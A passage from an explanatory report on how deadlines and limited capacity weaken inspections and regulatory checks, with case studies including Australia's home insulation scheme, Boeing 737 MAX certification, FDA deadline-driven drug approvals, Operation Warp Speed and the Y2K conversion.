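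Inspecting every roof was never realistic. An inspection cost about A$1,422, nearly as much as the original rebate limit of A$1,600 and more than the A$1,200 limit that applied from November. At that price, inspecting all 1.16 million installations would have cost about A$1.65 billion, more than the A$1.45 billion the government spent on installing them.

Inspectors also had trouble getting access. About 8% of the 15,009 inspection reports were incomplete or recorded that no inspection had taken place, sometimes because nobody was home or the ceiling had no hatch. Installers had also entered incomplete telephone numbers for more than 5,000 homes, which made the owners hard to contact.

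The inspections then produced more findings than the department could handle. It cut the target to 400 a week in January 2010 so that its staff could analyse the results they already had. When the programme closed in February, the department had not acted on 328 recommendations to remove installers from the register. Between late October and mid-April, the compliance section asked for 54.2 more staff and received 26.

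Better use of the existing staff would have helped. Staff sometimes confirmed by telephone that an installer had claimed for work that had not been done, but then referred the installer for more checks, such as a roof inspection, whose results could take five or six weeks to arrive. ANAO also found that the department never used its own data to identify the riskiest installers, mainly because the compliance team had too few people to do the analysis.

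By March 2010, inspectors had completed 13,808 roof inspections. About 71% of the installations met all the requirements, 10% had safety hazards, 18% had other quality problems and 1% looked like fraud. The department had chosen some addresses because it suspected the installer, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many of the 1.1 million homes had such problems.

Four installers died during the programme. The Conversation reported a royal commission's finding that their deaths would not have happened if the government had designed and implemented the scheme properly. More roof inspections would probably not have saved them, because inspectors came after the installation. Compulsory training from the start might have done more. Inspections could still protect the people living in the house, and the installer's other workers, if the department acted quickly on what it found.

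The state and territory governments, which regulated workplace safety, also lacked capacity. The Canberra Times noted that the number of homes insulated each year had risen fifteenfold, which would overwhelm any existing inspection service. The environment department had assumed that state consumer agencies would handle disputes, but nobody had given them extra staff.

After the programme closed, the government expected to spend A$424 million on inspecting homes and repairing unsafe work. According to ANAO, the government assigned more resources to the repairs and closure than it had to the programme at its peak.

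Bad insulation also has causes other than rushing. Markson (2025), in *Weak oversight and overly complex design*, reports that almost all the external wall insulation installed under a British scheme from 2021 needs major repairs. Britain's National Audit Office blamed an overly complex design, weak oversight and unclear responsibilities.

### Medical devices in the European Union

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required more evidence from manufacturers and made notified bodies reapply for approval under stricter rules. As a result, the checks took longer and fewer bodies were available to do them.

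Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until 26 May 2024 to replace them. By early 2023, the notified bodies clearly couldn't finish the work in time, and hospitals risked losing devices they had used safely for years. In March 2023, EU legislators moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

Legislators chose to delay, but they delayed the stricter checks and let the products stay on sale. Patients kept access to existing devices, and the notified bodies didn't have to rush, but devices that nobody had assessed under the new rules could remain on the market for several more years. That is easier to defend for a device with a long safety record than for a new one, and the extension applied only to existing devices.

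Setting a separate, earlier deadline for applications also spreads the work better than a single deadline. To qualify for the extension, manufacturers had to apply by the original deadline of May 2024, so the notified bodies could see the demand years ahead. But a manufacturer that applies early can still delay the check by being slow to supply its evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every new aircraft. American law lets it delegate much of this work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries.

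Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model that airlines were already ordering in large numbers, so a delay could have cost it sales. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA did not have complete information about the change when it certified the aircraft. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

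A US House committee reported in 2020 that schedule and cost pressure at Boeing had put safety at risk. It also criticised the FAA's oversight and the conflicts of interest among employees who checked their own company's work.

We can't know whether FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had done all the checking. Boeing's employees knew the aircraft better and could see changes sooner. But their knowledge helps the regulator only if they can report problems without risking their careers. The regulator also needs enough experts of its own to notice when a routine change has become dangerous and take back the checking of it.

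### Why capacity takes time to build

Suppose four inspectors can finish 10 checks a month, and their manager hires two trainees. Each trainee needs three months of training and takes up half of one experienced inspector's time. For those three months the team can finish only 7.5 checks a month, and afterwards it can finish 15. It makes up the lost work about four and a half months after hiring the trainees. If the deadline is two months away, hiring them reduces the number of checks the team can finish in time from 20 to 15.

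An oversight body with money can hire trained people from outside, but it may then lack the staff to act on what they find. This happened to Australia's environment department, which paid contractors A$8.6 million, mostly for inspections and audits. The department also lost staff while it was recruiting, and didn't reach its planned staffing level until December 2009, about four months after claims had passed the expected number.

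Outside inspectors also need checking. The US Defense Department relies on private organisations to assess whether certain contractors meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. An individual must complete training and pass exams to become a certified professional, then do more of both to become a certified assessor. Each assessing organisation must meet 12 requirements, including an assessment by government staff against the same 110 requirements. A nonprofit called the Cyber AB manages the process and authorises the organisations.

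DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 organisations that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. All 11 met 10 of the requirements, but the auditors found gaps in the checks on the other two:

- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct for two organisations. It said the documents might have gone missing when it changed computer systems.
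- It had not verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified at four of them.
- It had not adequately verified at any of the 11 that both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead worked there. For staff members, it accepted an email address that matched the organisation's usual format, which somebody who had left the company might still have.

The auditors also watched government staff assess three candidate organisations. They concluded that two should have failed because their procedures for closing unused accounts were incomplete. The Defense Department accepted the finding for one but disputed it for the other.

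The DoD Office of Inspector General attributed the gaps in authorisation to the lack of a process for checking the Cyber AB's work, not to a deadline. It did not show that any of the 11 organisations was incompetent. The auditors didn't choose their sample statistically, so we can't assume that the other 37 had the same problems.

In *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*, Shaw (2026) reports that the certification rule took effect on 10 November 2025 and that contractors were already booking assessments months ahead. The Defense Department is introducing the rule in four phases, which should spread out some of the demand. Authorising new assessors with less vetting would shorten the queue faster, but if those assessors missed more faults, they would issue more certificates without necessarily adding inspection capacity.

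## What deadlines do to the regulator's own decisions

An overloaded inspectorate can let its queue grow, but an equally overloaded regulator with a time limit on each decision will soon miss its deadlines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has worked under such limits since the early 1990s. The date of every approval and many of the safety problems discovered later are on record. Researchers can therefore check whether the FDA behaves differently as a deadline approaches, and whether the drugs it approves at the last minute have more safety problems.

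### Why regulators prefer to be on time

Carpenter and colleagues expect regulators to favour deciding on time, because a missed deadline is easier to see than a poor decision. A rough calculation shows how much this difference could matter.

Suppose that missing a deadline would cost a drug regulator $10 million of next year's budget. It could meet the deadline by skipping a month of checks, but that would add a 10% chance of approving a dangerous drug, and the scandal from that would eventually cost it $100 million. The expected cost is $10 million either way. But perhaps people trace only half of such mistakes back to the review, and only a fifth of those come to light while the current director is in office. The director can then expect the skipped checks to cost 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $1 million, during their tenure, which is a tenth of the cost of missing the deadline.

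A conscientious director may still choose to wait, but will have to explain the delay at once and may never be able to prove that it prevented harm.

Carpenter and colleagues predict from this that decisions will bunch just before a deadline and that the bunched decisions will turn out worse. For example, suppose that without a deadline, reviewers would finish reviewing ten drugs at a rate of one a month, from month 7 to month 16. Now suppose the law sets a deadline at the end of month 10, and the regulator is willing to cut a review by up to three months to meet it.

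| Month of decision | Drugs without a deadline | Drugs with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 to 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 14 to 16 | 3 | 3 |

Three of the four decisions in month 10 are now rushed. If a fully reviewed drug has a 5% chance of a serious safety problem after approval and a rushed one has a 15% chance, the average risk for that month's decisions is 12.5%. The three slowest drugs still get a full review. The regulator can't meet their deadline without cutting more of the review than it is willing to, and it has little reason to hurry once the deadline has passed.

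A bad record in month 10 could also reflect the difficulty of the drugs themselves. Three of them would have taken longer without the deadline, perhaps because their trial results were more worrying, and such drugs might cause more problems even after a full review. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the worst record should belong to the drugs in months 14 to 16, rather than to those in month 10, as we would expect if rushing were to blame.

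### The 1992 user-fee law

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Its critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about which ones it refused. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between Congress, the FDA, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, the FDA would use them to hire more reviewers, and patients would get new drugs sooner.

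The review clock starts when a company first submits its application. The FDA originally had 12 months to review a standard drug, but when Congress renewed the law in 1997, this led to a 10-month limit. The limit is six months for a priority drug, which treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or clearly improves on existing ones. The FDA has to meet these limits for nine applications in ten. In a year with 30 applications, it could be late with three, and it would make sense for those to be the drugs with the hardest safety questions.

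Missing the targets too often could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. The money also makes the law's effects harder to measure. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so a simple comparison of drugs approved before and after the law mixes the effect of the deadlines with the effect of more reviewers.

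### Did approvals bunch?

Carpenter and colleagues looked at 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They divided each review into months and estimated the hazard of approval, which is the rate at which the FDA approves drugs that are still waiting. The table shows hazard ratios, which compare this rate with a baseline:

| Type of review | Two months before the deadline month | Deadline month | Two months after |
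|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6-month deadline | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10-month deadline | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Before the law, approvals had not bunched in these months. The best evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching is that it moved when the limit was cut from 12 months to 10 in 1997. The ratio for month 10 rose from 0.4 under the old limit to 7.8 under the new one. It's hard to see what else would have made reviews of difficult drugs start finishing two months earlier.

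Approvals fell less clearly after the deadline than the theory predicts. For priority drugs, the ratio was still 11.1 in month 7, perhaps because some approvals came just a few days late. For standard drugs under the 10-month limit, approvals fell by about half in month 11, but the difference could have been due to chance. The sample also leaves out drugs that the FDA refused, so it can't show whether refusals bunched too.

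### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Carpenter had already published a study of this question with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved near its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or if the FDA later added a "black box" to its label, a prominent warning about a serious risk.

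The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, as reported by KFF Health News, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the difference from almost fivefold to threefold.

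These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. By our calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. If three of the 13 had actually been approved at another time, the figures would be about 12% and 6%, and the interval would include zero. Carpenter admitted to leaving out "four or five" black box warnings, which could affect a result that rests on so few cases, though he insisted that the FDA had missed many as well.

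According to CTV News, the drugs approved just before their deadlines included several famous failures. Among them were the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the diabetes drug Rezulin, which was withdrawn in 2000 for causing liver problems. These cases show how much harm a bad approval can do, but they don't show that the deadlines caused the bad approvals.

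In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They examined 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and counted a drug as near its deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, whether the drug had priority, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and how many drugs the company had already had approved. The table shows how approval near the deadline was related to later problems, with 95% intervals that we calculated from the published standard errors:

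| What happened later | Ratio for drugs approved near the deadline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company dropped a form or dose of the drug | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The figure for safety alerts compares alerts per drug and covers only the 247 drugs approved since 1996. The other figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 3.3 would raise a 5% chance to about 15%. The ratio for withdrawals is the most alarming and the least certain, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 32.

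Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs approved near a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. They then compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved before the 1992 law after reviews of similar length, and again found more problems among the near-deadline drugs. The older drugs had no deadline, so a long review alone can't explain the difference. But doctors and regulators became better at detecting side effects over those decades, which could make the newer drugs look worse.

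### What reviewers may have skipped

The FDA does some of the most important work of a drug review at the end. It writes the label, which tells doctors who shouldn't take the drug and what to watch for, and it may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications. They and the inspectors worried that the deadlines made it harder to consult advisers and encouraged reviewers to rush the labels.

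Carpenter and colleagues found some support for this in drugs approved between 1986 and 2006. Drugs under the deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs without them. Committee reviews also seemed rarer among drugs approved close to the deadline, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models. Skipping the committee can also weaken the label. Committees discussed the label at each of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, and only two of those discussions were brief.

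If a rushed label is the main problem, some of these drugs may have been worth approving but needed a stronger warning from the start. When a black box warning comes two years late, patients who take the drug in the meantime can still be harmed. The remedy would be to protect the last few weeks of the review, which might not require moving the overall deadline.

### The FDA's objections

The FDA rejected the 2008 findings immediately. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the agency's records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, the head of drug evaluation, said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready. According to CTV News, she added that the agency could refuse approval if it had any question about safety.

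Woodcock's point is serious because the deadline requires a decision, and a refusal counts as one. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say that refusing a drug before the deadline often just hands the work back to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation. A reviewer with doubts can therefore meet the deadline safely by refusing. Patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time, but this may not carry over to drugs, because the patent office presumes that an application is valid and so examiners have no similarly safe option. Still, refusing a drug that patients are waiting for also attracts attention. Carpenter told reporters that deadlines were "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve.

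The two sides also seem to have counted different things. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But in Carpenter's corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were approved near it.

One possible reason is that the 2012 study measures time from the first submission. If the FDA refuses a drug and the company applies again, the second review can have its own deadline. The FDA might count an approval just before that second deadline as "on deadline", while Carpenter's team would put it in the comparison group. That group would then include drugs the FDA had reviewed twice, and perhaps some it had rushed the second time. We can't tell which way this would bias the result.

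Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later made a broader criticism in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the 2012 study contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's letter about the 2008 study.

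The FDA's economists were defending their agency's decisions, and Carpenter was defending his own research, so neither side was neutral. But both had access to the data, and a link that disappears after reasonable corrections isn't secure. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. In our example of moving three drugs, the result is no longer statistically significant, even though the near-deadline drugs still have almost twice the rate of severe problems.

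We think there is strong evidence that approvals bunch before the deadline, but much weaker evidence that this makes drugs less safe. The threefold difference could easily be an overestimate. A better test would separate the drugs approved well before the deadline from those approved after it. If the late approvals had the fewest problems, the difficulty of reviewing the drugs would be an unlikely explanation.

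### What patients gain from faster review

Comparing near-deadline drugs with others doesn't show whether the 1992 law did more harm than good. Even if the deadlines made some approvals less safe, they may have brought many more useful drugs to patients sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net effect may have been positive.

If a new heart drug would prevent 50 deaths a month, approving it two months earlier would save 100 lives. If the faster review also adds a 10% chance of missing a dangerous side effect, it is still worthwhile unless the side effect would kill more than 1,000 people before anyone found it, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. For a drug that prevents only two deaths a month, the limit falls to 40. This supports a shorter deadline for important new drugs than for ones that add little to existing treatments.

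It's difficult to put real numbers into this sum. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of adverse events linked to a death. They warned that such reports are only suspicions that the drug was responsible, and that many cases go unreported. We wouldn't use that figure as a count of deaths, and it doesn't measure how many deaths a longer review would have prevented.

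A slow review can also do harm that goes unseen, because regulators rarely record a patient who dies waiting for a drug as a victim of the delay. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented American research group, argues that strict standards can deprive patients of helpful drugs now and discourage companies from developing new ones. Before the law, regulators got more blame for a dangerous drug than for a useful one that arrived late, so a visible deadline may correct a bias towards caution.

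But faster access helps patients only if the drug works. One AIDS activist who had seen campaigners and regulators work together to speed up access later regretted the result. He said patients had received drugs known to be toxic without rigorous evidence that they improved health.

### The national priority voucher

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review selected drugs within one or two months of a complete application. A standard review typically takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

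To receive a voucher, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities. McGovern (2026) explains in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that each voucher applied to one product and was not transferable. The company got more contact with the FDA and a rolling review, in which reviewers start on the finished parts of an application before the rest arrives. A council from several fields then reviewed the drug.

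Some of this could save time without reducing the checking. If a review takes 50 months of staff time, five people need ten months to finish it, and 25 people could in principle do it in two. But the extra 20 would have to put aside their work on other drugs, and the FDA's drug centre had lost nearly 20% of its staff to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations. It was also on its fifth director in a year, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*.

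Staff also reported pressure to skip steps. The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application isn't missing anything essential, which alone would use up a two-month review. Eli Lilly, which had a voucher for an obesity pill, wanted this check done in a week, and the two sides settled on two weeks. When reviewers raised concerns about gaps in the application, a senior official told them, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." A health department spokesman wouldn't discuss the case but said reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

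The programme also changed who decided whether to approve a drug. FDA scientists and their immediate supervisors had nearly always made that decision. Under the programme, a committee of senior officials voted on it, and the scientists who had reviewed the drug had no vote. The White House had also started to announce vouchers alongside deals in which companies agreed to cut their prices. In one case, staff had to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a press conference. The politicians who wanted quick approvals had influence over the people granting them, as they did with the reactors that the Energy Department had to authorise by the Fourth of July.

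Each approval still needed a signature. George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug centre, declined to sign, and he left the agency in November 2025 over an unrelated lawsuit. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, was next in line, but she also declined after looking into the legal questions. The task then went to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer.

The Independent attributes these refusals to doubts about who had the legal authority to approve the drugs. The refusals may also reflect the difference in visibility that Carpenter and colleagues describe. An official who signs an approval certifies that the drug is safe and effective, and investigators or lawyers may question that official if the drug later harms people. The signer therefore has a personal reason to care about a distant and uncertain harm, while the people who set the target may not.

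Makary left the FDA in May 2026. At a public hearing in June, Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, said the programme endangered patients by shortening reviews and gave decisions to political appointees. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the programme was necessary, since many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews.

On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The French version of the report, Wingrove and Abutaleb's *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, cites internal documents and six people familiar with the matter. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and the council of political appointees had stopped working. Companies could still apply, but one source said their applications made no progress.

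The FDA denied that the programme had ended. Its spokesperson said in BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* that work on the pilot was "ongoing" and that career staff were still meeting their commitments to faster reviews. The health department said it was using comments from the June hearing to improve the programme. These statements could be true even if nobody expects to award another voucher. The nine products that Psychiatric Times counts as still in the programme could get the fast review or go back to waiting 10 to 12 months.

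By then, the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, five of them after Makary's departure. For several, the programme had brought approval forward by eight months or more, which is a large gain if the drugs work as expected. BioSpace also reports that the council hadn't vetted the two most recent approvals, a pancreatic cancer drug and a cholesterol pill, so career staff could evidently finish voucher reviews without it.

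It is too early to say whether the faster reviews missed anything. All 12 approvals came within the 17 months after the launch, and serious side effects can take much longer to appear. Twelve drugs is also a very small sample. In Carpenter's corrected figures, 15% of drugs approved near the deadline eventually needed a black box warning or left the market. If each of the 12 drugs had the same chance, there would still be a 14% chance that none of them ever did.

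## Ways to protect checking when the date cannot move

The payroll department can't move 1 April, but it can build fewer functions, pay fewer people through the new system at first, spend more money, or keep the old system ready in case the new one fails. These choices either give the testers more time or limit the harm from whatever they miss. Most of them work only if the department makes them months ahead.

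### Building less

Suppose the managers notice in October that the builders are falling behind. They drop the screens for booking holidays and claiming expenses, which saves five weeks. The builders then finish three weeks late instead of eight, and the testers get the ten weeks they need. By March those screens would be finished, so dropping them then would save no building time and would give the testers one more change to test.

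Cutting scope can leave staff claiming expenses on paper, perhaps for years. It can also go badly wrong, as it did when the managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system removed functions needed to pay people correctly.

### Giving the testers their own time

Managers can also plan for the builders to be late. If the department's projects usually overrun by eight weeks and the tests need ten, the builders should aim to finish 18 weeks before the launch, in late November instead of on 31 December. The builders may use the eight spare weeks only if the lead tester agrees. This leaves five fewer weeks for building, so the department has to build less or hire more builders early on.

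Many companies reserved time like this in the 1990s, when they had to repair software that couldn't handle the year 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that most set a target of December 1998, a year before the real deadline. But some replaced their systems instead and couldn't resist adding new features. Many of these projects overran up to the real deadline, so the companies cut testing short. An early target does little to protect testing if everyone knows that missing it has no consequences.

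Testers can also start before the builders finish. Suppose four of the ten weeks of payroll tests concern parts that are ready by the new year, and the testers run those tests while they wait for the rest. If later changes force them to repeat a quarter of this work, they have seven weeks of tests left when the complete system arrives, instead of ten. With a five-week window, they are two weeks short instead of five. The danger is that managers count an early test as passed and never repeat it after the design changes.

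### Starting with fewer people

In a staged release, the department might pay 2,000 of its 40,000 staff through the new system in April and the rest through the old one. Clerks can then check every payslip from the new system by hand, and if 0.5% are wrong, about 10 people get the wrong pay instead of 200. If the clerks find no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.15%. That limit applies only to staff like those in the first group, so the group should include part-timers.

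The department should decide in advance what would justify adding more people to the system, such as two monthly pay runs within the error limit. It should also leave enough time between stages to notice errors and respond. Phoenix's two-month gap was too short for this, whereas Missouri halted the later phases of its accounting system after trouble with the first. Staging is expensive because the department has to run two systems and keep their records consistent.

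### Who can stop the launch, and on what grounds

Testers' findings have more force when someone outside the project controls the hold point, because that person didn't promise the date. Outside reviewers need time (Britain's nuclear regulator suggests allowing three months), and they can judge only the evidence they receive. The arrangement also fails if the politicians who set the date have power over the reviewer, as they did with the Energy Department's reactors.

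The decision-maker will find it easier to stop a launch if everyone has agreed beforehand what counts as failure. Suppose the department decides in January to launch only if 1,200 random payslips contain no errors. A system that gets 0.5% of payslips wrong then has a 0.2% chance of passing. In March the testers find three errors, and each has a good explanation, such as a clerk mistyping a date. If the board will excuse up to three errors, the faulty system's chance of passing rises to 15%.

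Strict conditions will sometimes stop a good system, so the department should argue about the threshold in January, when nobody knows who will benefit from it. Managers can also get round a rule against severe defects by relabelling them as less severe. There is little direct evidence on how well such conditions hold up under a deadline. Birmingham City Council's second Oracle programme set defect thresholds, but it isn't publicly known whether they have ever stopped anything.

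### Keeping a way back

No board will enforce a stop condition if stopping leaves 40,000 people unpaid, so the department needs a fallback, such as a three-month extension of the old payroll contract. Suppose the extension costs £400,000, and there is a 10% chance of a failed launch that would cost £5 million without it. The extension would save £500,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worth buying even though there is a 90% chance the department won't need it.

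A fallback has to work when the department needs it. The old system's operators may have left for other jobs, or the new system may have changed so many records by May that nobody can move them back. The department should rehearse going back to the old system and set a date for deciding whether to do so. Somebody also has to watch for errors after the launch, or the department won't know it needs the fallback until the extension has run out.

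### Operation Warp Speed

The US government combined several of these arrangements in Operation Warp Speed, its effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the health and defence departments launched it in May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 they had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

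Manufacturers normally wait for trial results before they make a vaccine in bulk. In some cases, the government took on the financial risk so that companies could start large-scale manufacturing during the trials. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money, but nobody would receive the vaccine. If an early production run costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of working, the expected loss is $500 million, in exchange for having doses ready months sooner.

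The programme also backed six vaccines that stimulated immunity in different ways, which made them less likely to all fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was about 98%.

Companies saved time in the trials too, mostly by running the stages in parallel. One company took three weeks to review its mid-stage data and start preparing its final trials, a step that might normally take six months. At least half began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and relied partly on earlier vaccines made with the same technology. One company didn't look for the lowest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. This reduced the scope of the trials without lowering the standard of proof.

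All six companies still tested their vaccines on a small number of people before starting large trials. The FDA acted as the hold point. Before authorising a vaccine, it wanted final-stage trials to show safety and effectiveness "in a clear and compelling manner". The first two vaccines it authorised, in December 2020, were about 95% effective. The FDA is part of the health department, which also helped run the programme, so the hold point wasn't completely outside the project.

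Some of the checking did shrink. The FDA authorised both vaccines after trials had followed participants for a median of two months, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. According to GAO, most side effects appear within a month and a half, but some are too rare to show up in a trial. The Pfizer vaccine caused about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses. At that rate, there would be an 80% chance of no such reactions in a trial that gave 20,000 doses. Monitoring after the launch detected these reactions, and more than 70% of them occurred within 15 minutes, when many patients would still have been near someone who could treat them.

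The programme kept its large trials, and the first vaccinations took place on 14 December, ahead of the January target. But by the end of January the companies had released only 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal, because factories, materials and trained staff were scarce.

Few projects could copy all of this. Besides the money, the government had the power to move vaccine suppliers' orders ahead of other customers', and army engineers to oversee factory construction. Scientists already knew the vaccine technologies well, and the virus was so widespread that trials could produce results quickly. A payroll department also can't stockpile correct payslips, so its nearest equivalent to early manufacturing is to pay for an extension of the old system in January, before it knows whether it will need one.

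### The year-2000 conversion

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, and GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, warned of an "Immovable Deadline". It divided the work into five phases:

1. Awareness: make senior managers understand the problem.
2. Assessment: list every system and rank it by importance.
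3. Renovation: repair, replace or retire the systems.
4. Validation: test them, separately and together.
5. Implementation: put them into use, if necessary alongside the old ones.

Agencies had to convert the systems critical to their work, while marginal ones could wait. The guide called for repairs to be finished by mid-1998 because testing was expected to take over a year and more than half of the resources. Agencies were to write their test plans and start on contingency plans during assessment, before any repairs began. The guide was weaker on independent checking, which it said agencies "may consider" and could assign to their own quality staff and internal auditors.

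Federal agencies started their Y2K work late. Only half of the 24 largest had finished their assessments by the end of August 1997, and the other half accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. In 1998 President Clinton set up a council, headed by John Koskinen, to coordinate the work.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the share of critical systems ready for 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. Congress held over 100 hearings, publicly graded the agencies and provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. Outside reviewers were much more active than the 1997 guide had required. GAO alone issued more than 160 reports and statements to Congress, so it was partly judging its own work when it called the effort a success. The agencies also put off other computer projects, which they still had to do afterwards.

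Testers could set a computer's clock forward and see what would happen, whereas most projects can't rehearse their launch so exactly. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at a car plant in 1997, according to Thomas, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out.

The fallbacks proved useful. Just after midnight, Greenwich time, the Defense Department lost the ability to process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems. Backup procedures met its most urgent needs until it restored the system on 3 January. Thomas attributes this failure to a bad year-2000 repair, a reminder that hurried fixes can create faults. In February, Louisiana's system for checking who qualified for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, failed for about ten hours because it didn't recognise 29 February as a valid date. Staff had other ways to check.

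### Was the effort necessary?

Very little went wrong with Y2K, either because people had prepared well or because the danger was never great. Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the spending was wasted. He cites estimates of A$12 billion for Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Italy prepared much less than the English-speaking countries, and many small firms hardly prepared at all, yet they had few serious problems. He thinks organisations should have checked a few critical systems and fixed the others if they failed.

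Quiggin blames lopsided incentives. A manager who spent too much could say that the spending had prevented a disaster, while one who spent too little might end up in court if anything broke. Managers of ordinary projects have an incentive to test too little, because a late launch is much more noticeable than a missing test.

Thomas replies that engineers found and corrected thousands of faults, including one that would have disabled Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. He also explains that latecomers did well because suppliers had already corrected many of their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Italy had also made some preparations. By one estimate, it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States.

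Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait too, if waiting was so cheap. One answer is that somebody had to pay for the tools first, and a country that waits risks not having them in time.

Quiggin's best argument uses the year before the deadline. Gartner, a consultancy, had expected 35% of the failures to happen in 1999. Since no critical systems were reported to have failed that year, he argues that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But by the rule of three, a year with no failures is still consistent with an expected number of about three. If those three were 35% of the total, nearly six more would be expected after 1999. Repairs that organisations had already made also helped to prevent failures in 1999.

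Neither man was neutral. Thomas led the year-2000 consulting business at Deloitte, and Quiggin had written sceptical newspaper columns before the date. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called the repairs a success but some of the new hardware unnecessary. We think the case for checking critical systems in advance is strong. For other systems, Quiggin is probably right that many organisations could have waited, but nobody seems to have evaluated the spending well enough to say how much they could have saved.

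### What deadlines do well

Without a deadline, a project can always justify another month of testing, because there is always another fault to find. Meanwhile, people go without the system's benefits. The United States had recorded 449,020 COVID-19 deaths by 5 February 2021, or more than 1,200 a day over the previous year. An extra month of vaccine trials would have had to prevent a great deal of harm to justify the wait. Faster drug reviews can help patients for the same reason.

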